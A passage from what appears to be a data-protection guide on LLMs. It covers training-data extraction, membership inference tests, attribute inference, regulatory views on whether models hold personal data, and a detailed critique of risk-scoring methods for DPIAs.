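Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested models that anyone can download. The largest models had not memorised most of the books in the study, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous ones almost completely.

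These results do not transfer directly to personal data. Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation, and a famous novel appears on the web in many copies and quotations, while a tenant's letter probably appears in only one place. But personal data can be repeated too. A club secretary's phone number may appear at the bottom of every page of the club's website, and a company that fine-tunes a model often trains it on the same letters several times.

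### Membership inference

In membership inference, the tester already has a record and tries to tell from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. This can work even if the model never reproduces any of the record. How much a correct answer reveals depends on the dataset. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, gives the example of data about a rowing club's members, where anyone who can infer that Alex's record was in the data learns that Alex belongs to the club. The same inference would reveal that Alex was a patient if the model had been fine-tuned on a clinic's letters, but very little if it had been trained on a general crawl of the web.

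The obvious clue is the loss, since training lowers it on the training text. But the loss is also low for any predictable text, such as a standard letter about a rent increase. Stronger methods correct for this with reference models, which the tester trains in the same way as the target, some with the record and some without it. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), the tester compares how well the target's loss on the record fits each group:

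Λ = p(loss | record included) / p(loss | record left out)

A ratio of 1 gives no information about whether a record was in the training data, and a higher ratio suggests that it was. The tester flags every record whose ratio is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the training records but also flags more of the others by mistake.

Researchers often summarise an attack's performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

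### Does it work on large models?

Before 2025, published results on membership inference against LLMs conflicted. Several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8, but their non-members were texts that had appeared after the model's training ended, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer topics and wording. When other researchers drew members and non-members from the same pool, the attacks often did barely better than guessing. Either the attacks were too weak, because nobody had trained enough reference models at that scale, or LLMs retain too little about any single record for such attacks to work.

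*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. In the main experiment, the researchers made one pass through the training text for each model, using an amount suited to the model's size, and attacked the model using LiRA with 128 reference models.

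The attack did slightly better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size. A model with 85 million parameters was the most vulnerable, while the largest had an AUC of only 0.553. Training repeatedly on the same text had a larger effect than size. When the researchers trained a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the text instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

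Longer records and records used late in training were easier to detect. For many records, however, the attack's result could change with the random order of the training data. A developer who retrains a model on the same data therefore cannot assume that the old test results still hold for each person.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the records that were easiest to detect were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores, 713 had been in the training data. The most extractable of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, or roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt by the formula above. An assessor needs both tests because a record that is easy to detect can still be hard to extract.

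This experiment settles only part of the dispute, by showing that strong attacks can work on pre-trained language models and that earlier failures were partly due to weak methods. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's commercial LLMs. The researchers also knew how the target had been trained and could draw on the same pool of text, which an outsider usually cannot do. Their results are better read as an upper limit on how well weaker attacks would work on similar models than as a forecast for a commercial chatbot.

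Fine-tuned models deserve separate tests because fine-tuning datasets are smaller and often more private. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares a range of attacks on such models. In one set of results, an attack with an AUC of about 0.72 found 30% of the training records at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 5.3% at 1%. The AUC alone does not show how few records the attack finds when false positives must be rare.

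### Making a 1% rule usable

Barberá's sample rule for accepting the risk is that membership inference should succeed less than 1% of the time. The rule needs a more exact definition of success. If half the test records come from the training data, random guessing is right half the time, so no ordinary model could pass. An attack that was right only 1% of the time would be alarming, because anyone could reverse its answers and be right 99% of the time.

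A workable version sets a maximum true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, for instance 1% at 0.1%. Suppose a clinic tests its fine-tuned model with 10,000 letters from the training data and 10,000 similar letters that it left out:

| | Training letters | Other letters |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 100 (1%) | 10 (0.1%) |

The attack flags 110 letters, of which 100 are training letters, so a flagged letter has about a 91% chance of being a training letter (100 / 110). Random guessing at the same false positive rate would flag about ten training letters and ten others, and so be right half the time. A model that only just meets the 1% limit may therefore still let an attacker guess with fair confidence that 100 patients' letters were in the training data.

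The 91% applies only when half the candidates are members. If π is the share of members among the candidates, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the reliability of a flag is:

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If 1% of the candidates were in the training data, only about 9% of flags are correct. A stranger testing a long list of names would therefore mostly flag people who were not in the data. A patient's relative who already suspects the truth starts with a much higher prior probability (π), so the same flag can be close to proof.

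The clinic should also report how uncertain these figures are. With only ten false alarms, another sample of the same size could easily produce five or sixteen, which would put the reliability at 95% or 86%. The clinic should check who the 100 patients are, too. If most of them have rare diseases, the risk for that group is much higher than the overall rate of 1%.

### Guessing traits from someone's writing

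An LLM may be able to guess someone's city from their mentions of a tram line, a school holiday and a local word for bread roll. Staab, Vero and colleagues tested this ability in *Beyond Memorization*, which the EDPB refers to in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). They had models infer traits such as location, income and sex from the comments of several hundred public Reddit profiles. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% right with its first guess.

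That experiment dates from 2023. Models have since become much more capable, but developers may have trained them to refuse such requests, so a controller needs to test the model it plans to use. It should compare the model's accuracy with simple guessing. If 70% of the users are men, a model that infers sex correctly 70% of the time does no better than guessing "male" every time. The test needs consenting volunteers or invented profiles, because checking guesses about real customers' health or religion would create the data that the controller is trying to protect.

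The housing association could test its assistant by giving it volunteers' messages, asking it ordinary questions about repairs, and then checking its answers and stored memory for traits that nobody had mentioned. This is more realistic than asking the model outright to profile someone. The association may want to run both tests, since a staff member with access to the logs could ask for a profile.

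### How much of the risk is memorisation?

In a 2025 position paper, *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have paid too much attention to memorised training data and too little to more immediate threats. These include the collection of users' conversations, leaks from prompts, agents with access to private accounts, and the use of LLMs to profile people. Barberá and Popa-Fabre similarly write that privacy discussions often overlook fine-tuning, integration and deployment, although products draw heavily on personal data at these later stages.

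Extraction tests do not detect leaks from the systems around a model. In March 2023, a fault unrelated to memorisation exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles, and a perfect score on every extraction test would not have prevented it. Nor would it prevent an agent from disclosing an appointment from somebody's calendar. When an organisation uses a hosted model, the logs, documents and memory around the model will usually contain far more sensitive information about its customers than the model does.

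It is harder to show that memorisation is a small part of the total risk, because no common scale exists for adding up a leaked chat, an inferred illness and a memorised phone number. Memorisation also deserves extra weight in a DPIA because memorised data are hard to erase and a developer cannot recall copies of a published model. Its share of the risk also depends on the organisation. For a clinic that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters and shares the model with other clinics, memorisation may well be the main risk.

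### Is the model itself personal data?

Tests of memorisation and membership inference also help establish whether the GDPR applies to a trained model. If the model contains personal data, storing or sharing it counts as processing, and people can exercise their rights over the model as well as the associated files. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR covers the training, the prompts and the answers, but not the model itself.

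In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of any person in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. This likelihood must be insignificant, taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to give out personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

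Testers need direct access to the model, because an output filter does not stop someone who has the model itself. A model that anyone can download has to withstand a wider range of attacks than one that only a company's employees can reach. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the test covered. The attacks listed in the Opinion include attribute and membership inference, the reproduction of training text, and attempts to reconstruct training data.

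The developer must also document its processing adequately. According to the Opinion, the documents should ideally include evidence of how well the model resists attacks. This may cover who ran the tests, when and how they ran them, the results, and the ratio of training data to parameters. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find a breach of accountability.

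**The Hamburg view.** The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the German city-state's data protection authority, had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that LLMs do not store personal data at all. In its example, a model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments is about anyone, and the model stores only how such fragments tend to follow one another. An IP address or a vehicle identification number, by contrast, points to a particular device or car, and through it to a person.

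The argument about fragments would also imply that no written text is about anyone, because individual letters of the alphabet are not. The relevant question is whether training on text about a particular Mia Müller enables the model to combine the fragments into something true of her. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB likewise holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

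Research on the internal workings of models also counts against Hamburg's claim that training removes the link to individuals. Barberá and Popa-Fabre report that Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in one of the company's models that responds to mentions of Margaret Thatcher, including her age and country. However, as a former prime minister, Thatcher appears in an enormous amount of text, and the finding does not show that models have similar patterns for private individuals.

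Hamburg also argues that extracting training data, even if researchers can sometimes do it, takes disproportionate effort because it requires expertise and money, may be illegal, and can only be confirmed against the original training text, since the model may have invented the result. The point about confirmation is a good one, as Nasr and colleagues had to compare ChatGPT's output with a huge collection of web text. But the $200 they spent on fees is hardly disproportionate, and someone who extracts a phone number can check it by calling, without the training text.

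Hamburg also notes that membership inference does not prove that a model stores a record. Hayes and colleagues' results agree with this, since the records they could detect were practically impossible to extract. Under the EDPB's test, though, a reliable inference about someone can be a problem even if the model never repeats the record.

VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, takes a position between the two. It regards the prompt as the means of identification, so the answer depends on whether people using a given application are reasonably likely to enter a prompt that identifies someone. This test suits a customer service chatbot that only staff can use, but it is less helpful for a published model, because the developer cannot know what people will ask.

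The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has not ruled on whether LLMs contain personal data, but in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) it clarified how the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the people who had commented that it would.

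Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the court's holding that personal opinions necessarily relate to the person who expresses them. The court also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient, who may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who would receive the data, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The court was interpreting the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, the ruling also applies to the GDPR because the two laws define personal data identically.

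Applied to LLMs, the judgment suggests that the same model could be personal data for its developer, who has the training text and can match the model's output against it, but anonymous for a customer who has neither the text nor direct access to the model. A developer cannot avoid responsibility by passing the model on. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB interprets the judgment to mean that data also become personal for the sender if the sender is reasonably likely to transfer them to someone who may be able to identify people. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download therefore has to consider what the most capable recipients could do with it.

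**The draft guidelines on anonymisation.** The EDPB adopted Guidelines 02/2026 on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, but they are still a draft. Under the draft, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or draw an inference about that person that is both specific and meaningful. Data that fail one of these three criteria need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

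The inference criterion matters most for LLMs, because a model does not usually contain separate records. An inference is specific if it concerns an identifiable person. It is meaningful if it can affect that person's rights or interests and depends on their data in the original dataset, not just on general knowledge. For example, a bank may learn from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and apply this to a new customer. The conclusion is personal data about the customer, but it does not make the old records personal data, because the customer was never in them.

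The same reasoning applies to most trait inference. If a model guesses a user's city from the user's own messages, this does not show that the model contains personal data, because the guess is based on the prompt and general knowledge, such as which city has a particular tram line.

When nobody can trace how a model reached an inference, the EDPB proposes comparing two versions of the model, one trained on the full dataset and one on a copy without any data about a person, here called John Smith. A conclusion about him comes from his data if only the first version supports it, and from general patterns if both do. LiRA uses nearly the same design, with reference models trained with and without a record, so the methods for this test already exist. Retraining a large commercial model for each person is not feasible, but a company that fine-tunes a small set of parameters on its own letters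 can run the test for a sample of people.

Under the draft, an inference must be accurate enough for someone to treat the person differently, but it need not be certain. In one example, a method correctly infers one employee's salary, but nobody can tell which of the inferred salaries is correct. The EDPB does not count this as a failure. The clinic's test is different because the attack flags 110 specific letters and is correct for 91% of them. The model would probably fail if the attacker can realistically start with candidates who have about a 50% chance of being patients.

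Several other points in the draft make anonymity hard to claim for an LLM:

- A method that succeeds against one person is enough. If a dataset contains both personal and anonymous data and nobody treats them separately, the whole set counts as personal data. It is hard to see how a developer could separate them inside a model's parameters.
- A contract that forbids extraction is not equivalent to a legal ban, and even a legal ban may not count if there is evidence that people will ignore it.
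- The EDPB warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
- AI agents are making these methods cheaper, so an assessment from 2024 may no longer hold.

### What evidence would be enough

| Position | Evidence that the model is anonymous | Evidence that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion 28/2024 | Extraction and inference tests with direct access to the model, covering current attacks, plus records of how the developer limited personal data | Someone can obtain one person's training data by reasonable means |
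| Hamburg authority | None needed for the stored model; tests of the system's answers still matter | None under the argument about fragments; cheap and lawful extraction would undermine the argument about effort |
| EDPS v SRB | Tests that reflect what a particular holder can do, with the access and extra information it can realistically get | The holder, or someone likely to receive the model from it, can identify a person |
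| Draft Guidelines 02/2026 | No specific and meaningful inference in tests, including comparisons with and without a person's data | A reliable inference about someone that works only if their data were in the training set |

No set of tests can prove that a large model trained on the web is anonymous for everyone in its training data, because nobody can test every person and every future attack. A developer has a better chance of showing anonymity with a small model, a carefully filtered dataset and training methods that limit the influence of any one record, such as differential privacy. For most commercial LLMs, it is safer to assume that the model contains some personal data. Relying on the Hamburg view is risky because the EDPB expects national authorities to take the utmost account of its Opinion.

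The housing association cannot test its supplier's model this way because it has neither the training text nor direct access to the model. It can ask for the supplier's test reports and check whether the testers had direct access, how many attempts they made per passage, and at what false positive rate they measured membership inference. A supplier's statement that "our model does not store personal data" is a legal opinion and does not replace these reports. If the association later fine-tunes a model on tenants' letters, it will have the training text and can run the tests itself before any tenant uses the assistant.

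## Scoring probability and severity

If the housing association tests a model fine-tuned on tenants' letters, the result is a percentage. The association must also cover risks in its DPIA that are not measured as percentages, such as a supplier keeping prompts too long, and decide which risks to deal with first. Barberá puts all of them on one scale with FRASP, her own framework for scoring the probability and severity of an AI system's interference with fundamental rights. She does not require it, and a team may instead discuss each risk and assign a level directly. But organisations are likely to copy a worked method with numbers, so it matters whether the scores change with the evidence.

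### How the method works

The assessor scores each risk from 1 to 4 on seven criteria for probability:

| Probability criterion | Score 1 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Once a year or less | Daily or continuous |
| Exposure to high-risk scenarios | No sensitive or high-stakes use | Critical settings such as healthcare |
| Historical precedents | No similar failures in comparable systems | Frequent and significant failures |
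| Environmental factors | Stable outside conditions | Outside conditions that create constant risks |
| System robustness | Several safeguards and backups | No safeguards, or frequent failures |
| Data quality and integrity | Accurate, unbiased and complete data | Seriously inaccurate, biased or incomplete data |
| Human oversight and expertise | Highly trained staff | Untrained or ineffective staff |

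The assessor then averages the criteria scores, either equally or with more weight on some criteria. An average of 1.0 to 1.5 means Unlikely, 1.6 to 2.5 Low, 2.6 to 3.5 High and 3.6 to 4.0 Very high.

Severity has eleven criteria, with the same scores and bands. The levels are Very limited, Limited, Significant and Very significant.

| Severity criterion | Score 1 | Score 4 | Stopper |
|---|---|---|---|
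| 1. Right affected and its legal limits | Routine, lawful restriction | Absolute right, or no lawful justification | Yes |
| 2. Personal data | Non-sensitive, public | Special categories and other very sensitive data | Yes |
| 3. People | Adults in ordinary situations | Children, disabled people, persecuted groups | Yes |
| 4. Purpose | Clearly legitimate and proportionate | Unlawful, unclear or disproportionate | Yes |
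| 5. Scale | Fewer than 100 people | More than 100,000 people | Yes |
| 6. Context | Does not aggravate the harm | Profoundly aggravates it | No |
| 7. Reversibility | Quickly and fully reversible | Irreversible | Yes |
| 8. Duration | Minimal | Permanent | Yes |
| 9. Speed | Gradual, with time to intervene | Too fast to intervene | No |
| 10. Transparency and accountability | Clear and effective | None | No |
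| 11. Knock-on effects | None | Severe | No |

Seven of these criteria are "stoppers", meaning the highest score among them sets the severity level, whatever the average. Without this rule, an irreversible harm could be rated "Very limited", because one 4 and ten 1s average only 1.27.

A matrix combines the two levels:

| Severity | Risk if Unlikely | Risk if probability is Low | Risk if High | Risk if Very high |
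|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

### The kitchen-equipment chatbot

Barberá applies the method to a company that sells kitchen equipment and plans a chatbot for its logged-in customers. The chatbot uses a fine-tuned off-the-shelf LLM and RAG, and can search a customer database with contact details, purchases and support tickets. The company is still designing the chatbot and has few test results, so the scores are fictitious. Eight of the eleven risks in Barberá's catalogue apply.

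For a data breach, the probability scores are 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 2, in the order of the table above. They add up to 15, and 15/7 is about 2.14, so the probability is Low. The eleven severity scores add up to 25, and 25/11 is about 2.27, which alone would mean Limited. But two stoppers score 3, so the severity is Significant. The other seven risks come out the same way:

| Risk | Score for past failures | Probability average | Severity average | Stoppers scoring 3 |
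|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 3 | 2.14 | 2.27 | Right, scale |
| Training data wrongly treated as anonymous | 4 | 2.29 | 2.09 | Right, reversibility |
| Harmful or false output | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Right |
| Denied rights | 3 | 2.14 | 2.00 | Right, reversibility |
| Repurposing | 3 | 2.14 | 2.18 | Right, purpose, scale, reversibility |
| Over-retention | 3 | 2.14 | 1.82 | Right, scale |
| Unlawful transfers | 3 | 2.14 | 1.82 | Right, scale |
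| Excess collection | 3 | 2.14 | 1.82 | Right, scale |

All eight risks have Low probability and Significant severity, so each is rated High. Barberá intends these levels to show which risks need attention first, but here the company learns only that every risk needs treatment.

### Why the probability never leaves Low

Only the score for past failures differs between the risks. The other six criteria have the same scores in every row and add up to 12. If h is the score for past failures, the average is:

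(12 + h) / 7

This is 1.86 when h is 1 and 2.29 when h is 4, and both are Low. The probability level would be the same whether the company found that no comparable chatbot had ever leaked customer data or that such leaks were frequent.

The definitions do not require this result. A chatbot may resist intruders well and still give false answers, so a team could score its robustness separately for each risk. But the example treats robustness, data quality and oversight as fixed features of the system, so six-sevenths of the average does not depend on the particular risk being scored.

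Weighting can make the evidence count, but it also gives the assessor a way to choose the result. The other six scores average exactly 2, so if past failures have a share w of the total weight, the average becomes:

2 + w(h − 2)

The risk reaches High at w = 0.3 when h = 4, and at w = 0.6 when h = 3. A company can therefore avoid a High rating by lowering w. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call such manipulation "risk hacking" and expect it where providers and deployers choose the method for assessing their own systems. An organisation that uses weights should set and justify them before it scores anything.

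The bands also have gaps between them. Seven scores that add up to 18 average 2.57, which falls between Low (up to 2.5) and High (from 2.6). Rounding to one decimal place gives High, while truncating gives Low. Barberá's example truncates, printing 16/7 as 2.28 although it rounds to 2.29. For a risk of Significant severity, this choice determines whether the result is High or Very high. The simplest fix is to count everything above 2.5 as High and to close the gaps at 1.5 and 3.5 in the same way.

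Averaging also assumes that the steps between scores are equal. For frequency of use, the scores run from yearly to monthly to weekly to daily, so use increases about twelvefold, then fourfold, then sevenfold. For the number of people, the upper limit rises tenfold from score 1 to score 2 and a hundredfold from score 2 to score 3.

A more basic problem is that the scale does not specify what the probability refers to. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance of rain, which can mean several things unless the forecaster defines the event. Suppose the kitchen chatbot reveals another customer's data in one conversation out of 100,000, and holds 1,000 conversations a day. For any single conversation, a leak is very improbable. Over a year, the probability of at least one is:

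1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

A DPIA should state the period a probability covers and whether it applies to one person, one conversation or the whole system. Otherwise, one assessor could reasonably rate a chatbot risk "Unlikely" and another rate the same risk "Very high".

### What the stoppers do to severity

Read literally, the stopper rule makes the severity average redundant, because the highest score among the seven stoppers always sets the level. The other four criteria cannot change it, so an opaque system whose harms spread too fast to stop gets the same severity as a transparent one whose harms develop slowly. In the chatbot example, the company fills in 88 severity scores, but the eight for the first criterion would have been enough, since they are all 3 and no stopper scores 4.

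Taking the highest score is still better than averaging, because a short duration does not make up for the exposure of somebody's medical history. But several stoppers describe the data or the people instead of the harm. Any risk to the tenant's son with asthma scores 4 on the third criterion because he is a child, which makes its severity Very significant. The matrix then rates the risk Very high even when it is Unlikely. That seems right if a neighbour might read his medical letter, but the method gives the same rating to keeping his first name in a log for a week too long.

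Any risk that affects more than 100,000 customers is rated Very high whatever its probability, so a company with that many customers may again find most of its risks in one category.

### The score after mitigation

The company then plans its measures, including encryption, access controls, restricted document searches, output filters, deletion schedules and contracts with suppliers. Barberá reports that these lower the severity to Limited and the overall risk to Medium, which the company still considers unacceptable. She does not show new scores. The remaining risk matters because, if it is high, a controller may have to consult the data protection authority before processing the data.

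For all eight risks to fall to Limited, every stopper that scored 3 would have to fall to 2 or lower. That means 17 separate scores:

| Stopper | Risks scoring 3 | Could the measures lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Right affected and its legal limits | All eight | Partly. Using less data may settle doubts about proportionality, but encryption does not change which right is at stake |
| Scale | Breach, repurposing, over-retention, transfers, excess collection | Only if they keep the number of people affected to 1,000 or fewer, for example by limiting how many records one account can open |
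| Reversibility | Wrongly assumed anonymity, denied rights, repurposing | Yes for denied rights, if deletion works. Hardly for personal data already in a trained model |
| Purpose | Repurposing | Yes, if the company gives up the questionable use |

Some of these reductions are plausible, but the planned measures seem unlikely to achieve all of them. For example, if the supplier processes every customer's data in a country without adequate protection, better passwords do not reduce the number of people affected.

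Most of the measures should instead make harm less probable, but the scoring method barely reflects this. If the company achieved the best possible score of 1 for robustness, data quality and human oversight, the average would be (8 + h) / 7, where h is the score for past failures. For the six risks with an h of 3, that is 1.57, which falls into the gap between Unlikely and Low. Only harmful or false output would clearly become Unlikely, at 1.43. The matrix would then rate that risk Medium with its severity unchanged, so the company could have reached the reported result without claiming that the harm had become milder.

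All eight risks would have been Medium from the start if the stoppers had not applied, because every severity average was already in the Limited band. Without new scores, nobody can tell whether the measures reduced the harm or the assessor stopped applying the stoppers.

### The Spanish and Council of Europe scales

Barberá's matrix and her short definitions of the four severity levels come from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. AEPD's *Risk management and impact assessment in processing personal data* uses them differently, however, because it bases likelihood on evidence about the particular risk:

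| Likelihood | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Very high | The risk factor is already present and does not depend on chance; the risk materialised at several organisations, or at this one, in the past year; an audit or study found important vulnerabilities |
| High | It materialised at any organisation in the past year; studies suggest a high likelihood; an audit or study found possible vulnerabilities; the technology is immature or uncertified |
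| Low | It materialised at any organisation in the past ten years |
| Unlikely | There is no evidence that it has ever materialised |

Two or more signs that point to the same level can justify a higher one, whereas in Barberá's average, low scores may offset a second warning sign. Intruders steal customer records from several companies every year, so a breach at the kitchen company would have a Very high likelihood. With Significant severity, the same matrix then gives Very high instead of High.

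The AEPD's rule for factors that do not depend on chance is especially useful because four of the eight chatbot risks (repurposing, over-retention, unlawful transfers and excess collection) depend mostly on contracts and settings. The company gave unlawful transfers an average of 2.14, although it could have asked its supplier where the servers are.

The Spanish criteria have weaknesses too. They use the number of incidents but not the number of organisations that had none, so any common type of accident soon looks Very high. They can also underrate a new risk that nobody has had time to observe, although the entry for immature technology partly prevents this. The AEPD's table for data breaches does account for time, with a likelihood that is low in the first year becoming medium within five years and high after that. This makes sense because an event with a 5% chance each year has about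 a 40% chance of happening within ten years.

The AEPD bases severity mainly on whether the harm can be reversed. It rates harm to fundamental rights, harm involving special categories of data and harm to children as "Very significant" if irreversible and "Significant" if not. The boy's first name in an old log would therefore not reach the top level merely because he is a child. But a separate list in the same guide rates processing the data of children under 14 as a "Very high" risk factor, so an assessor who starts from that list could reach a result close to Barberá's.

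HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's human rights method, divides severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility. Under the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the team considers these three factors and the probability of harm for each affected group, then chooses how to combine them, by calculation, matrix or rules. Barberá attributes to HUDERIA a four-level scale from "moderate or minor" to "catastrophic" harm, but HUDERIA's instructions for determining the risk level do not set such levels.

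This openness makes two HUDERIA assessments hard to compare, but it also avoids false precision. HUDERIA's most useful contribution is that assessors must consider which people would suffer the gravest impact and what proportion of each group the system would harm. In Barberá's method, scale depends on the total number of people affected. If an assistant gives wrong answers to 60 tenants, scale scores 1, even if those 60 are every deaf tenant the association has.

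### Criticism of risk matrices

Enríquez considers heat maps and symmetric risk matrices ineffective and believes that untrained risk managers are turning AI risk management into a "checklist placebo". He cites the risk analyst Louis Cox, whose 2008 article set a modest test that he called weak consistency, which requires every risk in a matrix's top category to be quantitatively larger than every risk in its bottom category.

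Barberá's matrix is inconsistent with the formula she also gives, in which risk is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose probability and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with the scale divided into four equal bands. A risk with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.8 falls in the Very high category, although its product is only 0.008. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.2 falls in the Low category, but its product is 0.14, more than 17 times as large.

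For fundamental rights, this failure is easier to defend than Cox's test suggests. The matrix is asymmetric by design, with the gravest harms ranked first so that a company cannot dismiss them as rare. Gasiola and colleagues also favour a "severity-first approach" under the AI Act. An organisation that uses this matrix should drop the multiplication formula from its DPIA, since the two give different results.

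The criticism is stronger where a matrix merges risks that need different responses. All eight chatbot risks share one cell, although the company could correct some by changing a contract and others only by redesigning the system. Enríquez wants risk managers to use the quantitative methods that data scientists know, including interval estimation, which gives a range instead of a single value. These methods work for leaks that a tester can count, but not for the severity of losing control over a medical record, where there is nothing comparable to count.

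### Can anyone score a right?

Some legal scholars object to the measurement itself as well as the arithmetic because, as Gasiola and colleagues summarise their position, measuring the value of a fundamental right is arguably a contradiction in itself. An insurer can treat a 10% chance of losing €1,000 as a cost of €100, because money from other cases can cover the loss. But if a landlord unlawfully refuses to show a tenant the file about her, correct answers to nine other tenants do nothing for her. Averaging can hide her loss among milder effects, and multiplying by likelihood can make a violation look acceptable because it is rare.

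The reply begins with the principle of proportionality, under which EU law allows limits on most rights if they are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Judges therefore already decide whether an interference is slight or serious, without giving it a number. Gasiola and colleagues find the same weighing in the AI Act. They point to its ban on emotion recognition at work, which exempts medical and safety uses even though these may interfere with the employee's rights just as much.

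The data protection authorities have also accepted likelihood as a factor. In a 2014 statement on the risk-based approach, which Barberá quotes, the Article 29 Working Party called for objective criteria such as the nature of the data, the category and number of people, and the purpose. It described the severity and probability of the impact as elements to take into consideration. That wording supports asking how likely a harm is, but not averaging the criteria or letting a low probability cancel out a serious violation.

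Proportionality therefore answers only part of the objection. It justifies grading interferences, but it also includes a necessity test that no score can replace. The right of access does not depend on a risk score either. Under its own acceptance rules, the company in Barberá's example rejects any risk that prevents customers from exercising their rights, unless the law provides an exception.

Her severity criteria are less clear on this point, because two of them mix harm with legality. A company must abandon an unlawful purpose or find a legal basis for it, however mild the consequences, but the criteria give such a purpose a 4, as if it were a very serious risk that the company might reduce.

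*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes assessing a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend by first estimating likelihood and severity, then applying a balancing test to decide whether the system is suitable. Gasiola and colleagues instead weigh the purpose first, so their risk estimate already reflects it. Separating the two steps suits a DPIA better because Article 35(7) lists necessity and proportionality separately from the risks, and because readers can see how serious a harm is before it is weighed against the benefits.

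### Repairing the method

An organisation can keep the four levels and the matrix and still correct most of these faults. The main change is to score each risk on its own evidence, which depends on the kind of risk:

| Kind of risk | Chatbot examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fact to look up | Storage periods, transfers, reuse by the supplier, unnecessary data | Contracts, settings, server locations |
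| An event to test for | Another customer's data in an answer, memorised text, false statements | Test conversations, with the number of attempts |
| An event to estimate | Intrusion, misuse by staff | Audits, incident logs, breaches at similar companies |

Facts do not need a probability. If the contract lets the supplier keep prompts indefinitely, the company should renegotiate it before scoring anything.

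The company should report leak rates from tests as a range. Suppose it runs 2,000 realistic conversations and another customer's data appear in three of them. The observed rate is 0.15%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 0.03% and 0.44% (95% confidence interval). At 50,000 conversations a year, that is about 15 to 220 leaks. Even if the test found no leaks, the upper limit would still be about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which would allow up to 75 leaks a year.

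Where evidence comes from judgement, several people can score the risk separately and record the lowest and highest levels. If their probability scores range from Low to High for a harm of Significant severity, the matrix gives a risk range from High to Very high. The DPIA should show both levels, because an average would hide the disagreement, and explain what information would resolve it.

If the company lowers a score after mitigation, it should name the measure responsible and explain why it affects that criterion. For example, limiting access to one customer's record at a time can justify a lower score for scale, but adding encryption can't justify a lower score for reversibility because it doesn't make a leak easier to reverse. Where possible, the company should repeat the original test with the measures in place and compare the two ranges.

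Finally, the DPIA should report the risk to the worst-affected group as well as to the typical person. In Barberá's example, customers score 2 for vulnerability throughout, which fits most of them. But one customer may have moved to escape a violent former partner, and a leak of her delivery address could put her in danger. The AEPD lists victims of gender-based violence among the people whose data carry a Very high risk.

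If her situation set the score for every risk, nearly every system would score Very high, since almost any large customer base includes someone like her. A separate row avoids this and can show how many people may be in her position, what could happen to them and which measure protects them in particular. For the kitchen company, one such measure is to keep delivery addresses out of the chatbot's search, since the chatbot does not need them to answer product questions.

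## Reducing the risks and deciding whether the remainder is acceptable

The measures an organisation can take depend on what it controls. A developer can change the training data and the training method, anyone who holds a copy of the model can alter it afterwards, and the company that runs the product controls its documents, logs, tools and filters. The kitchen company, for example, can keep delivery addresses out of its chatbot's search, but it cannot remove an address from a model that runs on a supplier's servers.

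### Filtering and deduplication

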